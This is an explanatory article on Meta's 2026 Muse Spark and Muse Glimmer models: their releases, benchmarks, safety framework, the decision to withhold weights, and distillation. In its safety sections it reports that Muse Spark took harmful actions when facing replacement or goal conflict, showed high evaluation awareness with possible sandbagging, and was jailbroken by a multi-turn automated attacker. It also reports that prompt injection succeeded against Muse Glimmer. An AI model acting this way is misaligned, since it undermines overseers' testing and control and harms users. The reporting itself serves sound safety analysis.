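The New York Times's sources were right that Avocado would miss March, though it did so by only eight days. They were also partly right about quality. Muse Spark was still behind Google's best model, which by then was Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than 3.0, and it was weak at coding, one of the weaknesses they had named. But it scored five points below the leaders and ahead of almost every other model, which is better than most readers of the March reports would have expected. Nothing Meta has published shows whether it improved the model a good deal in the last four weeks, when post-training could still have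 been under way, or whether the sources had seen unusually poor results.

Peers reported in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market* that Meta's share price rose 6.5 per cent that day, but noted that the whole market was up strongly, so the model can account for only part of the gain. Artificial Analysis wrote that Meta was "back in the AI race".

Many developers had built their projects on Llama and were less happy with the change of policy, which *Life After Llama* called a significant loss for them. Meta said, "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Zuckerberg was a little firmer on Threads, where he said that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Axios reported that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark itself under an open-source licence.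 Meta's own statement was weaker than either of these, since it expressed only a hope, gave no deadline and did not cover the model Meta had just released.

### The delayed API and Muse Spark 1.1

Wang had said in April that the API was "coming soon". In early June the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had repeatedly postponed it and had no release date. The Standard's *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers WSJ says* includes a Meta spokesperson's reply that early partners were already testing the API and that the company looked forward to releasing it that month. Open Source For You's *Muse Spark Delay Raises Questions Over Meta’s AI Monetisation Plans* mentions infrastructure needs and bugs found in testing as reported causes. The Next Web's *Meta keeps delaying the Muse Spark API developers were promised* remarked that a model without an API is "a demo, not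 a platform". The delay mattered because selling access was supposed to be one of the advantages of a closed model.

June passed without a public release. Meta opened the API on July 9, together with a new version of the model, described in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, notes that this was the first Spark model with an API, so most developers could not build on the April version. Access was still limited. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*, a guide by Meta staff (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026), describes the API as a public preview for developers in the United States.

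Meta had designed version 1.1 for agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by itself, using tools and checking the results. The context window grew from 262,000 tokens to a million, and Meta trained the model to shorten its record of earlier work while keeping the steps it would need later. The model could also operate a computer, writing a short script when that was faster than clicking through every step. It could divide a project among several subagents or act as one of them.

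The price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, with reasoning tokens counted as output. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI article, compares the output price with the $25 to $50 per million tokens charged for the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Zuckerberg accused other laboratories of charging "very extreme" prices with very high margins. Meta can afford to undercut them because it has advertising revenue.

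Version 1.1 had a low price per token and did not offset it by using many more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) estimated a cost of about $0.26 per task in its index, compared with $0.89 for GPT-5.4, which had the same overall score.

*Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported Meta's claim that the new version beat Google's latest Gemini in coding and reasoning tests. Artificial Analysis gave it 51 points, eight more than the April model on the same version of the index, and its coding score rose from 59 to 71. The new version matched GPT-5.4, one of the two leaders in April, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had by then reached 60.

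The hallucination rate fell from 73 to 38 per cent because the model declined to answer more often. Its share of correct answers fell slightly, from 45 to 41 per cent. The change is still useful for many purposes, since a wrong answer can do more harm than none.

### Muse Spark 1.2

The next version, Muse Spark 1.2, came out on August 5 with Muse Code, a command-line programming agent. Meta described the model as "a coding-focused update to Muse Spark 1.1" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Meta used much more computation to train it on coding tasks, including whole projects, and trained it together with Muse Code. The training data included records of the model working in Muse Code, filtered to keep the good ones.

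The passages that Willison quotes do not say whether version 1.2 keeps the base model of 1.1, and Meta's post on 1.1 does not say whether that version kept the April one. The word "update" suggests further post-training of the same base. So does the timing, since four weeks is a short time to pre-train a new model, though Meta could have started one earlier.

*Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that coding scores in Meta's own tests rose from 76.2 to 82.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures command-line work, and from 53.0 to 59.3 per cent on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) found a smaller improvement on Terminal-Bench, from 78 to 80 per cent, and a drop of two points on a test of scientific programming. The agent software around a model can affect such results, and Meta had fitted this model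 closely to its own agent software.

In the independent tests, version 1.2 improved most at office work such as preparing presentations and analyses. Its rating there rose by 260 points, putting it fifth among all the models tested. The update was promoted as an improvement in coding, and office work may have benefited because both depend on keeping a long task on track.

The standard price and context window did not change, but the model used more tokens, and the cost per task rose from $0.29 to $0.40. Developers who let Meta use their data to improve its products could pay a discounted rate of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. The discounted output price is less than a twentieth of the standard one, which suggests that Meta values records of real programming work very highly.

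Meta released another closed version, Muse Spark 1.3, on September 2. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that the price stayed the same and that Wang spoke of strong demand for the cheaper data-sharing option. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) tested the new version and rescored the two before it. The table lists the firm's scores, which can be compared only within the same row because the index changed between some of the dates.

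| Date of the scores | April model | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Highest score by a rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 8 | 52 | – | – | – | 57 |
| July 10 | 43 | 51 | – | – | 60 |
| August 5 | 43 | 51 | 54 | – | 61 |
| September 2 | – | 53 | 57 | 61 | 66 |

The score of 61 is for the version of 1.3 that developers could use immediately. A slower version, which Meta gave only to partners, scored 62. By then, version 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model, and Meta published its weights in October, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced.

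## Why Muse Spark's weights were withheld

Meta publicly said it kept Muse Spark closed for safety reasons. Its testers could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and most of the safeguards against this would stop working once people could download the model and retrain it. Meta published a good deal of evidence about the danger but did not test what retraining would do. It also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed.

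### How Meta decides on a release

The rules are in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version is dated April 7, 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out. The framework covers catastrophic risks in three domains: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way of regaining that ability. In each domain, Meta describes "threat scenarios", chains of events that could end in catastrophe, and tests how much a model would contribute to them.

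The model then gets one of three ratings. "Moderate or lower" means it may have relevant abilities but could not contribute substantially to any scenario. "High" means releasing it could make a material difference to at least one scenario. "Critical" means developing it further would already be that dangerous, or that the model would be essential to carrying out a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned release.

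Meta assigns this rating before it adds safeguards, then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with them in place. A model rated high can still be released if the safeguards reduce the residual risk to moderate or lower. For example, on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons, Meta wants at least 80 per cent of responses to be refusals or otherwise safe. The minimum is 40 per cent when testers use typical tricks to get round the safeguards.

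In the first version of the framework, from February 2025, the instruction for high-risk models was "Do not release". In the new version, it is "Deploy with mitigations". The same revision also made it easier for a model to be rated high risk, which weakens the suspicion that Meta relaxed the rule a day before it needed to. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, but now it only has to contribute substantially to one.

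Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) confirms that the framework applies to open, API and closed releases. The framework does not forbid Meta to publish weights, and Meta counts outside inspection among the benefits of doing so. But an open release has to pass harder tests. Meta's testers must consider attackers who can train an open-weight model further, whereas attackers can only send requests to a closed one. The testers also have to train the open-weight model in the dangerous subjects themselves to estimate how capable it could become. If Meta later releases a closed model's weights, it has to update the safety report.

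### Muse Spark's ratings

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated April 28, twenty days after the release. Meta concluded that the model's chemical and biological abilities probably reached the high level before safeguards, and that the risk remaining after safeguards was moderate or lower. It rated cybersecurity and loss of control as moderate or lower.

Meta gave Muse Spark the high rating as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. Part of the evidence was the model's scientific knowledge. It scored 49.7 per cent on a test of practical problem-solving in virology, well above the human expert baseline. Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta had published a year earlier, scored 26.1 per cent.

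Legitimate researchers need the same knowledge, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. Meta therefore worked with the company Faculty on a second set of tests, which covered the steps where a real attacker would be most likely to fail. Muse Spark's answers were good enough to count as enabling on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about planning and carrying out an operation. Experts disagreed about how to design and score these tasks, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. They may also be too low, because the model had to answer without tools or internet access.

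With the safeguards on, Muse Spark refused 98.0 per cent of the dangerous biological requests in BioTIER and 99.4 per cent of those in a second set, about chemical agents. The BioTIER result is far above Meta's 80 per cent minimum and GPT-5.4's 75.4 per cent. But Meta measured these rates on the deployed assistant, with all its filters, so they do not show how often the bare model would refuse.

In cybersecurity, Muse Spark was well behind the best models. It solved 65.4 per cent of a standard set of hacking challenges at the first attempt, compared with 93.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark also solved none of ten longer scenarios.

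For loss of control, Meta looked at whether the model could undermine safety testing before release or monitoring afterwards. It judged that Muse Spark was still too limited at long independent work and struggled to pursue a hidden objective alongside its main task. A less reassuring result came from a test of how AI agents behave when their goals conflict with their instructions or they face replacement. Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta's framework gives 50 per cent as an example of the highest acceptable rate for a more capable model.

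### Evaluation awareness

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model might exploit this. It could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cooperatively than it would in ordinary use.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined Muse Spark for sabotage, covert actions and sandbagging, among other things. Its *Scheming research* reports that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed in any model up to then. According to Meta's launch post, Muse Spark often called the test scenarios "alignment traps" and cited the evaluation as its reason for acting honestly.

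Testers detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research (2026) calls awareness "verbalized" when the model states its suspicion there, and expects more capable models to be better at concealing it. A high rate of verbalized awareness is therefore hard to interpret, because Muse Spark may recognise tests more often than other models, or it may just write down its suspicions more often.

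In its own tests, Meta found that Muse Spark suspected it was being evaluated in 19.8 per cent of samples from public benchmarks but in only 2.0 per cent of those from internal ones. Meta then checked 20 evaluations for signs that this suspicion changed the model's behaviour, and found evidence of it in three. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision. They were mainly outside evaluations with publicly available materials, which may have been easier for the model to recognise. Meta conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

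This finding does little to weaken the case for withholding the weights. If Muse Spark had held back on the chemical and biological tests, its real ability would be greater than its scores suggest, and the high rating would still stand. The finding casts more doubt on the reassuring rating for loss of control, which relies partly on how the model behaved when it may have detected that it was being observed.

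### What happens to the safeguards after a download

Some of Meta's safeguards run on its servers, and others are part of the model. The table shows what happens to each if people can download the weights.

| Safeguard | Where it is | After a download |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters on requests and answers | Meta's service | Gone, unless the new user installs some |
| Monitoring of live traffic and of long-term patterns of use | Meta's service | Gone, because Meta cannot see the requests |
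| Action against persistent misuse, such as closing accounts | Meta's service | Gone, because there is no account to close |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Still there, but further training can remove them |
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | The weights, as missing knowledge | Still there, until someone trains the model on that material |

Meta does not fully describe the service's protections, since that would help people defeat them, but some of its figures show that they block many requests the model alone would have answered. Muse Spark alone wrongly refused 11.0 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, while the assistant's Instant mode, which has the extra protections, wrongly refused 30.3 per cent.

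Even without retraining, the model's refusals were less reliable against a determined opponent. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules in 44.6 per cent of cases, compared with 37.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These were general requests, not specifically chemical or biological ones. When outside testers found ways past the safeguards, Meta fixed most of them in its assistant before launch, but it could not have done so for copies on other people's machines.

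Retraining is a more serious problem, because it can remove the refusals and leave the model's knowledge intact. To measure what Muse Spark could do, Meta used a "helpful-only" variant that had no safety training. This variant still refused some dangerous requests, but the testers got past most of those refusals with no apparent loss in answer quality. Someone with the weights, suitable hardware and some expertise could probably produce a similar variant.

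Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should resist attack better, because the attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. Meta filtered Muse Spark's training data, but the model still received a high risk rating, so the filtering had not removed enough.

Muse Spark was probably high-risk without safeguards, and Meta could call the residual risk moderate only because the safeguards worked. Anyone with the weights could run the model without most of those safeguards. An open release would therefore carry close to the original risk, which Meta's own rules would not allow.

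I think this is mostly right, but there are two weak points.

Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning in its assessment of Muse Spark because it assumed that users would not have the weights. The conclusion about an open release is therefore an inference from how such models generally behave.

The other weak point is that attackers could already download a similar model. Meta ran its tests of an attacker's hardest steps on a leading open-weight model, which it did not name. That model's answers counted as enabling on 8 of the 15 chemical tasks, 9 of the 16 biological ones and 12 of the 13 operational ones, almost the same as Muse Spark's. Axios's sources said in April that Meta did not want its open versions to add "new levels of safety risk", but on these figures Muse Spark would have added little risk.

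Meta's framework gives little credit for a rival's open model, because it treats a danger as new unless the same catastrophe would be possible with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. This rule makes sense, since the accepted level of risk would keep rising if every company could justify its release by pointing to the last one. These tests also left out tool use, which might make Muse Spark more dangerous than the comparison suggests.

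### Wang's explanations

In his first interview about Muse Spark, in the May 13 episode of the technology podcast Core Memory, *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, Wang said the model was "not suitable for open sourcing". In June he told Bloomberg that it had "triggered some high risk areas" early in its training, above all in biology, and that several other risks were also elevated. Telecomlive, which reproduced the remarks, added that Wang saw rival labs running into the same problem as their models grew.

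Wang's remark about biology agrees with the safety report, but he did not name the other elevated risks in the quoted remarks. Meta had rated neither cybersecurity nor loss of control as high, though a risk can be elevated without being rated high. He may also have meant an early version of the model, while the published ratings are for the finished one.

Or he may have been thinking of an open release. Meta's ratings depend on how it plans to deploy a model, and the April ratings applied only to the Meta AI assistant. Meta had put off a full assessment of whether the model could help skilled groups develop new biological weapons, partly because the first release had no API. If the weights had been downloadable, the cybersecurity tests would have had to include retraining the model, and the rating might have been worse. Meta has not published an assessment of the April model for an open release,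 so nobody outside the company can check whether it would have been.

In later reports, the ratings changed with the product. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (June 3, 2026) covers Contemplating mode, which Meta again released only within its own assistant. In the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers a version developers could reach through the API, Meta could no longer rule out that, before safeguards, the model posed a high risk in cybersecurity, as well as in chemistry and biology. The rating for loss of control stayed at moderate or lower.

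### Safety or money

Critics attributed the change to commercial motives. Elon Musk Podcast's *Meta abandons open source for Muse Spark* (2026) presents it as an economic strategy, on the grounds that free Llama weights in effect subsidised competitors such as DeepSeek. The podcast is a weak source, but CNBC and Bloomberg had pointed to similar motives in December.

Those reports appeared four months before Meta published any safety findings, which suggests that the company was already inclined to withhold the model's weights. Safety may still have been an early concern, because Wang said that the warning signs came early in training, and Avocado was in training by December.

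Wang's position is a reason for some caution, because as chief AI officer he was responsible for Muse Spark's success and was also one of the two people who decided its risk ratings. Bloomberg's sources had described him as an advocate of closed models before the ratings existed. Apollo Research provided an outside check on deception and evaluation awareness, but Meta itself judged that chemical and biological risk was high and that safeguards had reduced it enough.

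Safety also cannot explain everything that Meta withheld. The company kept the parameter count and architecture secret, which would be useful to competitors but of little use to someone planning an attack. Meta had also not yet had to give up a product it could sell in order to follow its safety rules. It released version 1.1 on the API in July, although it could not rule out that the model posed a high risk in two domains before safeguards were applied. The framework permits this because the safeguards on Meta's servers stay in place when customers pay for access, but it means that following the rules also served the company's commercial interest.

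Zuckerberg has made a different safety argument, in favour of wide access. In September, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he said he was more worried about a few laboratories controlling very capable AI, and criticised those that train advanced models without releasing them. A closed release like Muse Spark's only partly meets that objection, because people can use the model but Meta still decides who has access and on what terms.

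Both motives were probably real. The chemical and biological results gave Meta a serious reason not to publish these weights, and it would probably have hesitated even without the safety problem. In October it released the weights of a later version, Muse Spark Open, while keeping its strongest model closed. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act rewards this division through an exemption for open-source models.

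## Muse Glimmer, a small open model trained from Muse Spark

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first model with downloadable weights since Llama 4 sixteen months earlier. It has about 30 billion parameters, accepts text and images, and answers in text. Meta trained it largely to reproduce the output of Muse Spark, which was still closed at the time. It is the kind of smaller, related model that some people had guessed at in April.

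Meta designed Muse Glimmer for agents that run on a personal computer. An agent that manages someone's calendar, drafts messages and sorts files needs a lot of private data, which a local model can process without sending it off the machine. The agent can also work offline. IT-Online, which reprinted most of Meta's announcement, also lists programming and grading other models' answers as uses. Meta did not offer the model through its own API at launch, so people had to run it themselves or pay another company to host it.

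Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets people use the model commercially, alter it and sell the result, provided that they pass on the licence and existing notices and mark the files they changed. Meta's earlier open language models all had a Llama licence (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The Llama limit of 700 million users, compulsory "Llama" names and exclusion of European companies no longer apply. Willison (2026) called the new licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta's model card on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, even lists producing training data for other models as an intended use.

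The Open Source Initiative would probably still object to calling Muse Glimmer "open source". In October Meta published a detailed technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), but it describes the training data too generally for anyone to re-create it.

### How distillation works

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary pre-training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in the text, while distillation compares them with the probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigned at the same point. The model being trained, called the student, therefore learns the probabilities the teacher gave the alternatives as well as which token it ranked highest.

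The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The result is zero when both models give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

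0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats.

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this number. Each token's score is pushed in proportion to p − q, so the first token is pushed up by 0.2 and the other two down by 0.1 each. If the student were trained on the text alone and the first token came next, the pushes would be 0.5 up, 0.3 down and 0.2 down, and they would continue until the student gave that token all the probability. With a teacher, they stop once the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

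Muse Glimmer's vocabulary has 202,048 tokens, and storing a score for each one at every position in the training text would take an enormous amount of space. Meta kept only the 256 highest scores at each position, which it recorded during Muse Spark's pre-training. According to Megan Fu's memo, Avocado had finished pre-training by February. If that original version of Avocado was the teacher, Meta was already collecting the scores later used to train Muse Glimmer before Axios reported any plan for open versions, although it could have wanted them for another purpose.

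### The three training phases

For the first 95 per cent of pre-training, Meta trained the model only to reduce its divergence from Muse Spark. For the last 5 per cent, Meta switched to training it to predict the actual text. Keeping only 256 scores distorts what the model learns about rarer tokens, and the switch was meant to correct this.

During mid-training, Meta first added worked solutions and other reasoning examples, many of them synthetic, to the training data. It then extended the context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and added records of agents using tools. In this second part it stopped using the teacher's probabilities, which were less reliable on such long and unusual material.

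To produce much of the agent data, Meta's software invented people with jobs, hobbies and 10 to 14 contacts each, and filled imitation email, calendar and messaging programs with weeks of their correspondence. An agent then carried out tasks in these programs. Meta discarded attempts that failed or falsely reported success. When an agent reached its goal despite a bad step, Meta kept the attempt but did not train the model on that step.

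**Post-training.** Muse Glimmer first learned to imitate good examples, including high-scoring attempts by Muse Spark. Such examples rarely show a weaker model how to recover from its own mistakes, so in the next stage, on-policy distillation, Muse Glimmer generated its own answers and Muse Spark supplied its next-token probabilities at each point. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded success at reasoning and agent tasks. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that reinforcement learning worked better after on-policy distillation than directly after imitation.

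### Fitting the model on a personal computer

Muse Glimmer is a dense model, so it uses all its language parameters for every token, unlike a mixture of experts. A mixture of experts needs less arithmetic but no less memory, and home computers are short of memory. Meta compared the two designs by training series of small models, assuming that the final model had to fit into 32 gigabytes of memory. The dense design used the training computation 2 to 2.5 times more efficiently.

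A separate encoder with about 1.8 billion parameters turns images into tokens for the language model. A 448-by-448-pixel image becomes 256 tokens, and larger images can take up to 4,096.

The context window is about 131,000 tokens. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* says this is half what its closest rivals, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, support. But Muse Glimmer needs unusually little memory to store the intermediate results for earlier tokens, which models keep to avoid recomputing them. Raschka puts this at 52 kibibytes per token, compared with 64 for Qwen3.6 27B and 840 for Gemma 4 31B. Long texts take less memory than this figure implies, because three of every four layers use only the last 2,048 tokens and can discard anything older. Artificial Analysis estimates about 1.8 gigabytes for a full context.

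The weights take up far more. Without the image encoder, the model has about 27.8 billion parameters, which occupy 55.7 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. No consumer graphics card has that much memory, so Meta stored the weights less precisely, a technique called quantization. The software divides the weights into small groups, records a common scale for each group, and rounds every weight to one of a few levels (16 levels with four bits).

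At exactly four bits per weight, the model would take up 13.9 gigabytes. Meta's two compressed files are 16.8 and 19.7 gigabytes, or about 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight. The scales take up some of the extra space, and Meta kept the more sensitive parts of the model at five or six bits. For the larger file, a search program chose these parts by trying many combinations to find the one whose predictions diverged least from the uncompressed model's, using the same measure as in distillation.

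Average accuracy across 15 tests fell only slightly, from 75.7 per cent to 75.6 for the larger file and 74.8 for the smaller one, though losses on individual tasks may be bigger. With the image encoder and a second, much smaller model that speeds up the output, the two versions need roughly 23 and 20 gigabytes. Meta recommends them for machines with 32 and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory respectively, which still means a powerful personal computer, such as a high-end MacBook or one with an Nvidia RTX 5090 card.

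### The drafting model

The second model, called a drafter, predicts up to 15 tokens ahead in a single step. Muse Glimmer then checks all the predictions at once. If the fourth is the first wrong one, Muse Glimmer keeps the first three and supplies the fourth token itself, and the drafter starts again from there. Output quality does not change, because Muse Glimmer checks or supplies every token.

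This saves time because a computer normally has to read all the weights from memory to produce each token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. It can check 15 guesses after reading the weights only once.

On an RTX 5090, the drafter raised the speed from 74.9 to 233.4 tokens per second, a factor of 3.1. The speed rose less on Apple laptops, from 23.7 to 37.8 on an M4 Max and from 26.6 to 50.2 on an M5 Max. Meta measured these speeds with the model always choosing the most probable token. It recommends settings that allow more variety, so users may see a smaller gain. The speed also depends on how predictable the text is. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) found the drafter especially well suited to structured output such as code.

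### Comparison with Gemma and Qwen

Meta compared Muse Glimmer with two open models of similar size. The scores below are percentages, except for the office work rating.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP Atlas | Using software tools | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSearchQA | Research on the web | 74.6 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| τ³-Banking | Handling bank customers' requests | 23.5 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
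| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Realistic office work | 953 | 811 | 1141 |
| AIME 2026 | School mathematics competition | 94.7 | 89.2 | 94.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 |

Muse Glimmer beat Gemma on most tests. It was better than Qwen at calling tools and searching, but clearly worse at operating a computer and at office work, which also matter for a personal agent. Constellation Research wrote in *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* that it outperforms both rivals, which overstates even Meta's own figures.

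In an independent ranking by Artificial Analysis, which had early access, Muse Glimmer scored 35 points on the Intelligence Index, between Gemma with 30 and Qwen with 38. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, scored 14 on the same version of the index. Muse Glimmer's worst result was its hallucination rate of 82 per cent, against 49 per cent for Qwen. It answered about as many factual questions correctly as its peers, but it seldom declined to answer the others. The April version of Muse Spark had the same fault, and Muse Glimmer may have acquired it through being trained from Muse Spark.

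Muse Glimmer did not stay near the top of its class. A week later, Willison (2026) reported that Alibaba's new Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index.

Two other tests are directly relevant to the model's intended use. One gives a model private facts about a person and tests whether it shares only what a task requires. Muse Glimmer disclosed something inappropriate in 26.4 per cent of cases, compared with 12.1 per cent for Gemma and 53.4 per cent for Qwen, although Gemma also left out more of the information the task needed. The other test hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. These attacks succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time against Muse Glimmer, about as often as against Gemma. That is a high rate for a program with access to someone's messages and files, and Meta recommends that developers require a person to confirm any irreversible action.

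### What the reduction cost

The April version of Muse Spark took several of the same tests.

| Test | Muse Spark, April | Muse Glimmer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSearchQA | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| MMMU-Pro (problems with images) | 80.5 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.5 | 83.5 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts and figures) | 86.4 | 78.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39.9 | 22.0 |

The two models were not tested under identical conditions, so small gaps between their scores mean little. For example, Muse Glimmer answered only the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its score was almost the same as Muse Spark's on web research, but nearly half lower on very hard academic questions. *Life After Llama* gives the Muse Spark score for web research. Small models usually lose more knowledge than skill, and an agent that searches the web can look up some of the facts it lacks.

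Meta had also improved Muse Spark since April. Version 1.2 scored 57 on the index, compared with 35 for Muse Glimmer, so Meta's best model was still closed.

### The safety assessment

Meta had withheld Muse Spark's weights because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. According to Muse Glimmer's model card on Hugging Face, the smaller model does not count as "Frontier AI" under the scaling framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated its risk as moderate or lower in all three risk domains.

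Meta tested Muse Glimmer directly for chemical and biological risk. The model scored 37.0 per cent on the practical virology test, compared with 49.7 for Muse Spark, 43.5 for Gemma, 33.7 for Qwen and 48.0 for Kimi K3, a much larger open model from Moonshot AI. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, and so was unlikely to enable new threats. Meta also repeated its tests of the steps where a real attacker would be most likely to fail. It reported a rating of moderate or lower but gave no scores.

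Meta's reasoning here is fairly sound, since people could already download models with more knowledge. But Meta took rivals' open models into account, which it is mostly not supposed to do under its own framework.

The other two ratings, for cybersecurity and loss of control, are weaker because Meta inferred them from Muse Spark's ratings without testing Muse Glimmer. Muse Spark received those ratings as a closed model, without any test of malicious retraining. The model card does not mention any attempt to retrain Muse Glimmer for harmful purposes either. A model this small is probably not dangerous enough for the gap to matter much, but Meta's announcement that it had assessed the model "for open-weight release across all relevant categories" suggests more testing than the card describes.

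### Zuckerberg's essay

On the day of the release, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta). He had set out the same principles in the Wall Street Journal on July 28 (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026).

He argues that the safest course is to distribute superintelligence widely, and that the most dangerous is for laboratories to keep their strongest models to themselves. His main concern is the balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but defenders with the same ability would find and repair the weaknesses first. He also thinks no single AI could be benevolent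 to everyone, because people disagree about values.

The argument works best where attack and defence need the same skill, as they do in court. It works less well for biology, because nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen as quickly as a company can repair software. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He proposes stricter control of dangerous physical materials and faster approval of treatments, and says that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples appear. But the first example could be a catastrophe, and Meta could not take back weights that people had already downloaded.

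He is also too quick about alignment, which he defines as making an agent share its user's goals. He argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, the problem will have been solved. Wide use would show that people trust the agents, but that trust could be mistaken.

Zuckerberg says American labs face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips but opposes restricting access to foreign open models. He also says labs should give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems early. He defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". That principle would allow the reported use of rivals' models to train Avocado, but it would also make it hard for Meta to object if competitors trained on Muse Spark's answers.

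Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, read the essay as a challenge to the outlook of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, raised a more basic objection. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment", and called on governments to pause advanced AI development and shift it toward controllable tools. Zuckerberg assumes superintelligence is coming and asks who should have it, but Aguirre thinks companies should not be racing to build it, an objection that wide distribution does not address.

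Other critics focused on Meta's interests. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described a future that is "primarily good for Meta", and Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". PPC Land pointed out that the essay never mentions advertising, Meta's main source of income. Constellation Research argued that Meta, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, does not depend on selling models and can therefore use open ones to put pressure on those companies.

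### The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2

In the essay, Zuckerberg promised only to "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta was more specific elsewhere that day. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, which was five days old. Arkolith's *Meta's Muse Glimmer Puts Local AI Agents Back in Play* instead quotes Wang as saying that "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2 was coming soon. Like Meta's wording in April, "a version" could have meant something less than the model itself. But Meta had now named a particular model, and it published that model's weights in October, as PyTorch announced.

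## Muse Spark Open, the large open version

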